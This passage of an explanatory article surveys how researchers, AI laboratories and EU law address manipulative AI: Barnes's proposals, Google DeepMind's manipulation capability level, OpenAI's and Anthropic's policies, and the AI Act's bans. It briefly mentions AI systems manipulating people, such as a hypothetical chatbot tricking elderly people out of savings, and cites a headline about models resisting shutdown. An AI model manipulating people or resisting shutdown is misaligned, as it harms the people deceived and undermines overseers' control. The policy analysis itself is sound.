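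Attackers can read open research too, so publishing it doesn't automatically favour defenders. Which side benefits more probably depends on the finding. An account of a familiar tactic may help customers a lot, even though professional persuaders would learn little from it. Researchers would have more reason to delay publishing a new and unusually effective tactic with no known defence, at least until they had looked for a defence.

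### What safety researchers and laboratories have proposed

Barnes suggested four ways to protect society from persuasive AI: avoid building highly persuasive systems or limit the time people spend with them, identify manipulative systems so that society can ban or label them, build AI that filters out manipulative content, and give people other tools, such as ways to check that they are talking to a human. Barnes favoured identification and filtering, and also advised laboratories to prohibit persuasive uses of their products and avoid training models on unexamined customer feedback.

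None of these proposals was to withhold psychological research, which fits the essay's account that persuasive skill would come from feedback on conversations. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with a model and report their opinions afterwards. A developer with that much feedback would have little need for published psychological research.

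Google DeepMind has since added a "critical capability level" for manipulation to its safety rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the concern is that people could misuse such a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

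Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes two kinds of safeguard. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model, and deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, limit what users can do with it. Both control a model that is already capable, and neither depends on withholding knowledge from it. Version 3.1 also introduced lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

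Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes threat models and external testing.

Other laboratories have treated the risk differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk through rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set capability thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for persuasion, which the company covered in its usage rules.

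### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

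These bans apply whether a system learned its techniques from a journal, a novel or customers' clicks. They also don't prohibit ordinary persuasion. The charity's pledge email would be legal even if a model wrote it using Cialdini's principles, but a chatbot that tricked confused elderly people into giving away their savings would probably be illegal.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general models, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure. It does not single out psychological text, but a developer could choose to filter out research on influence.
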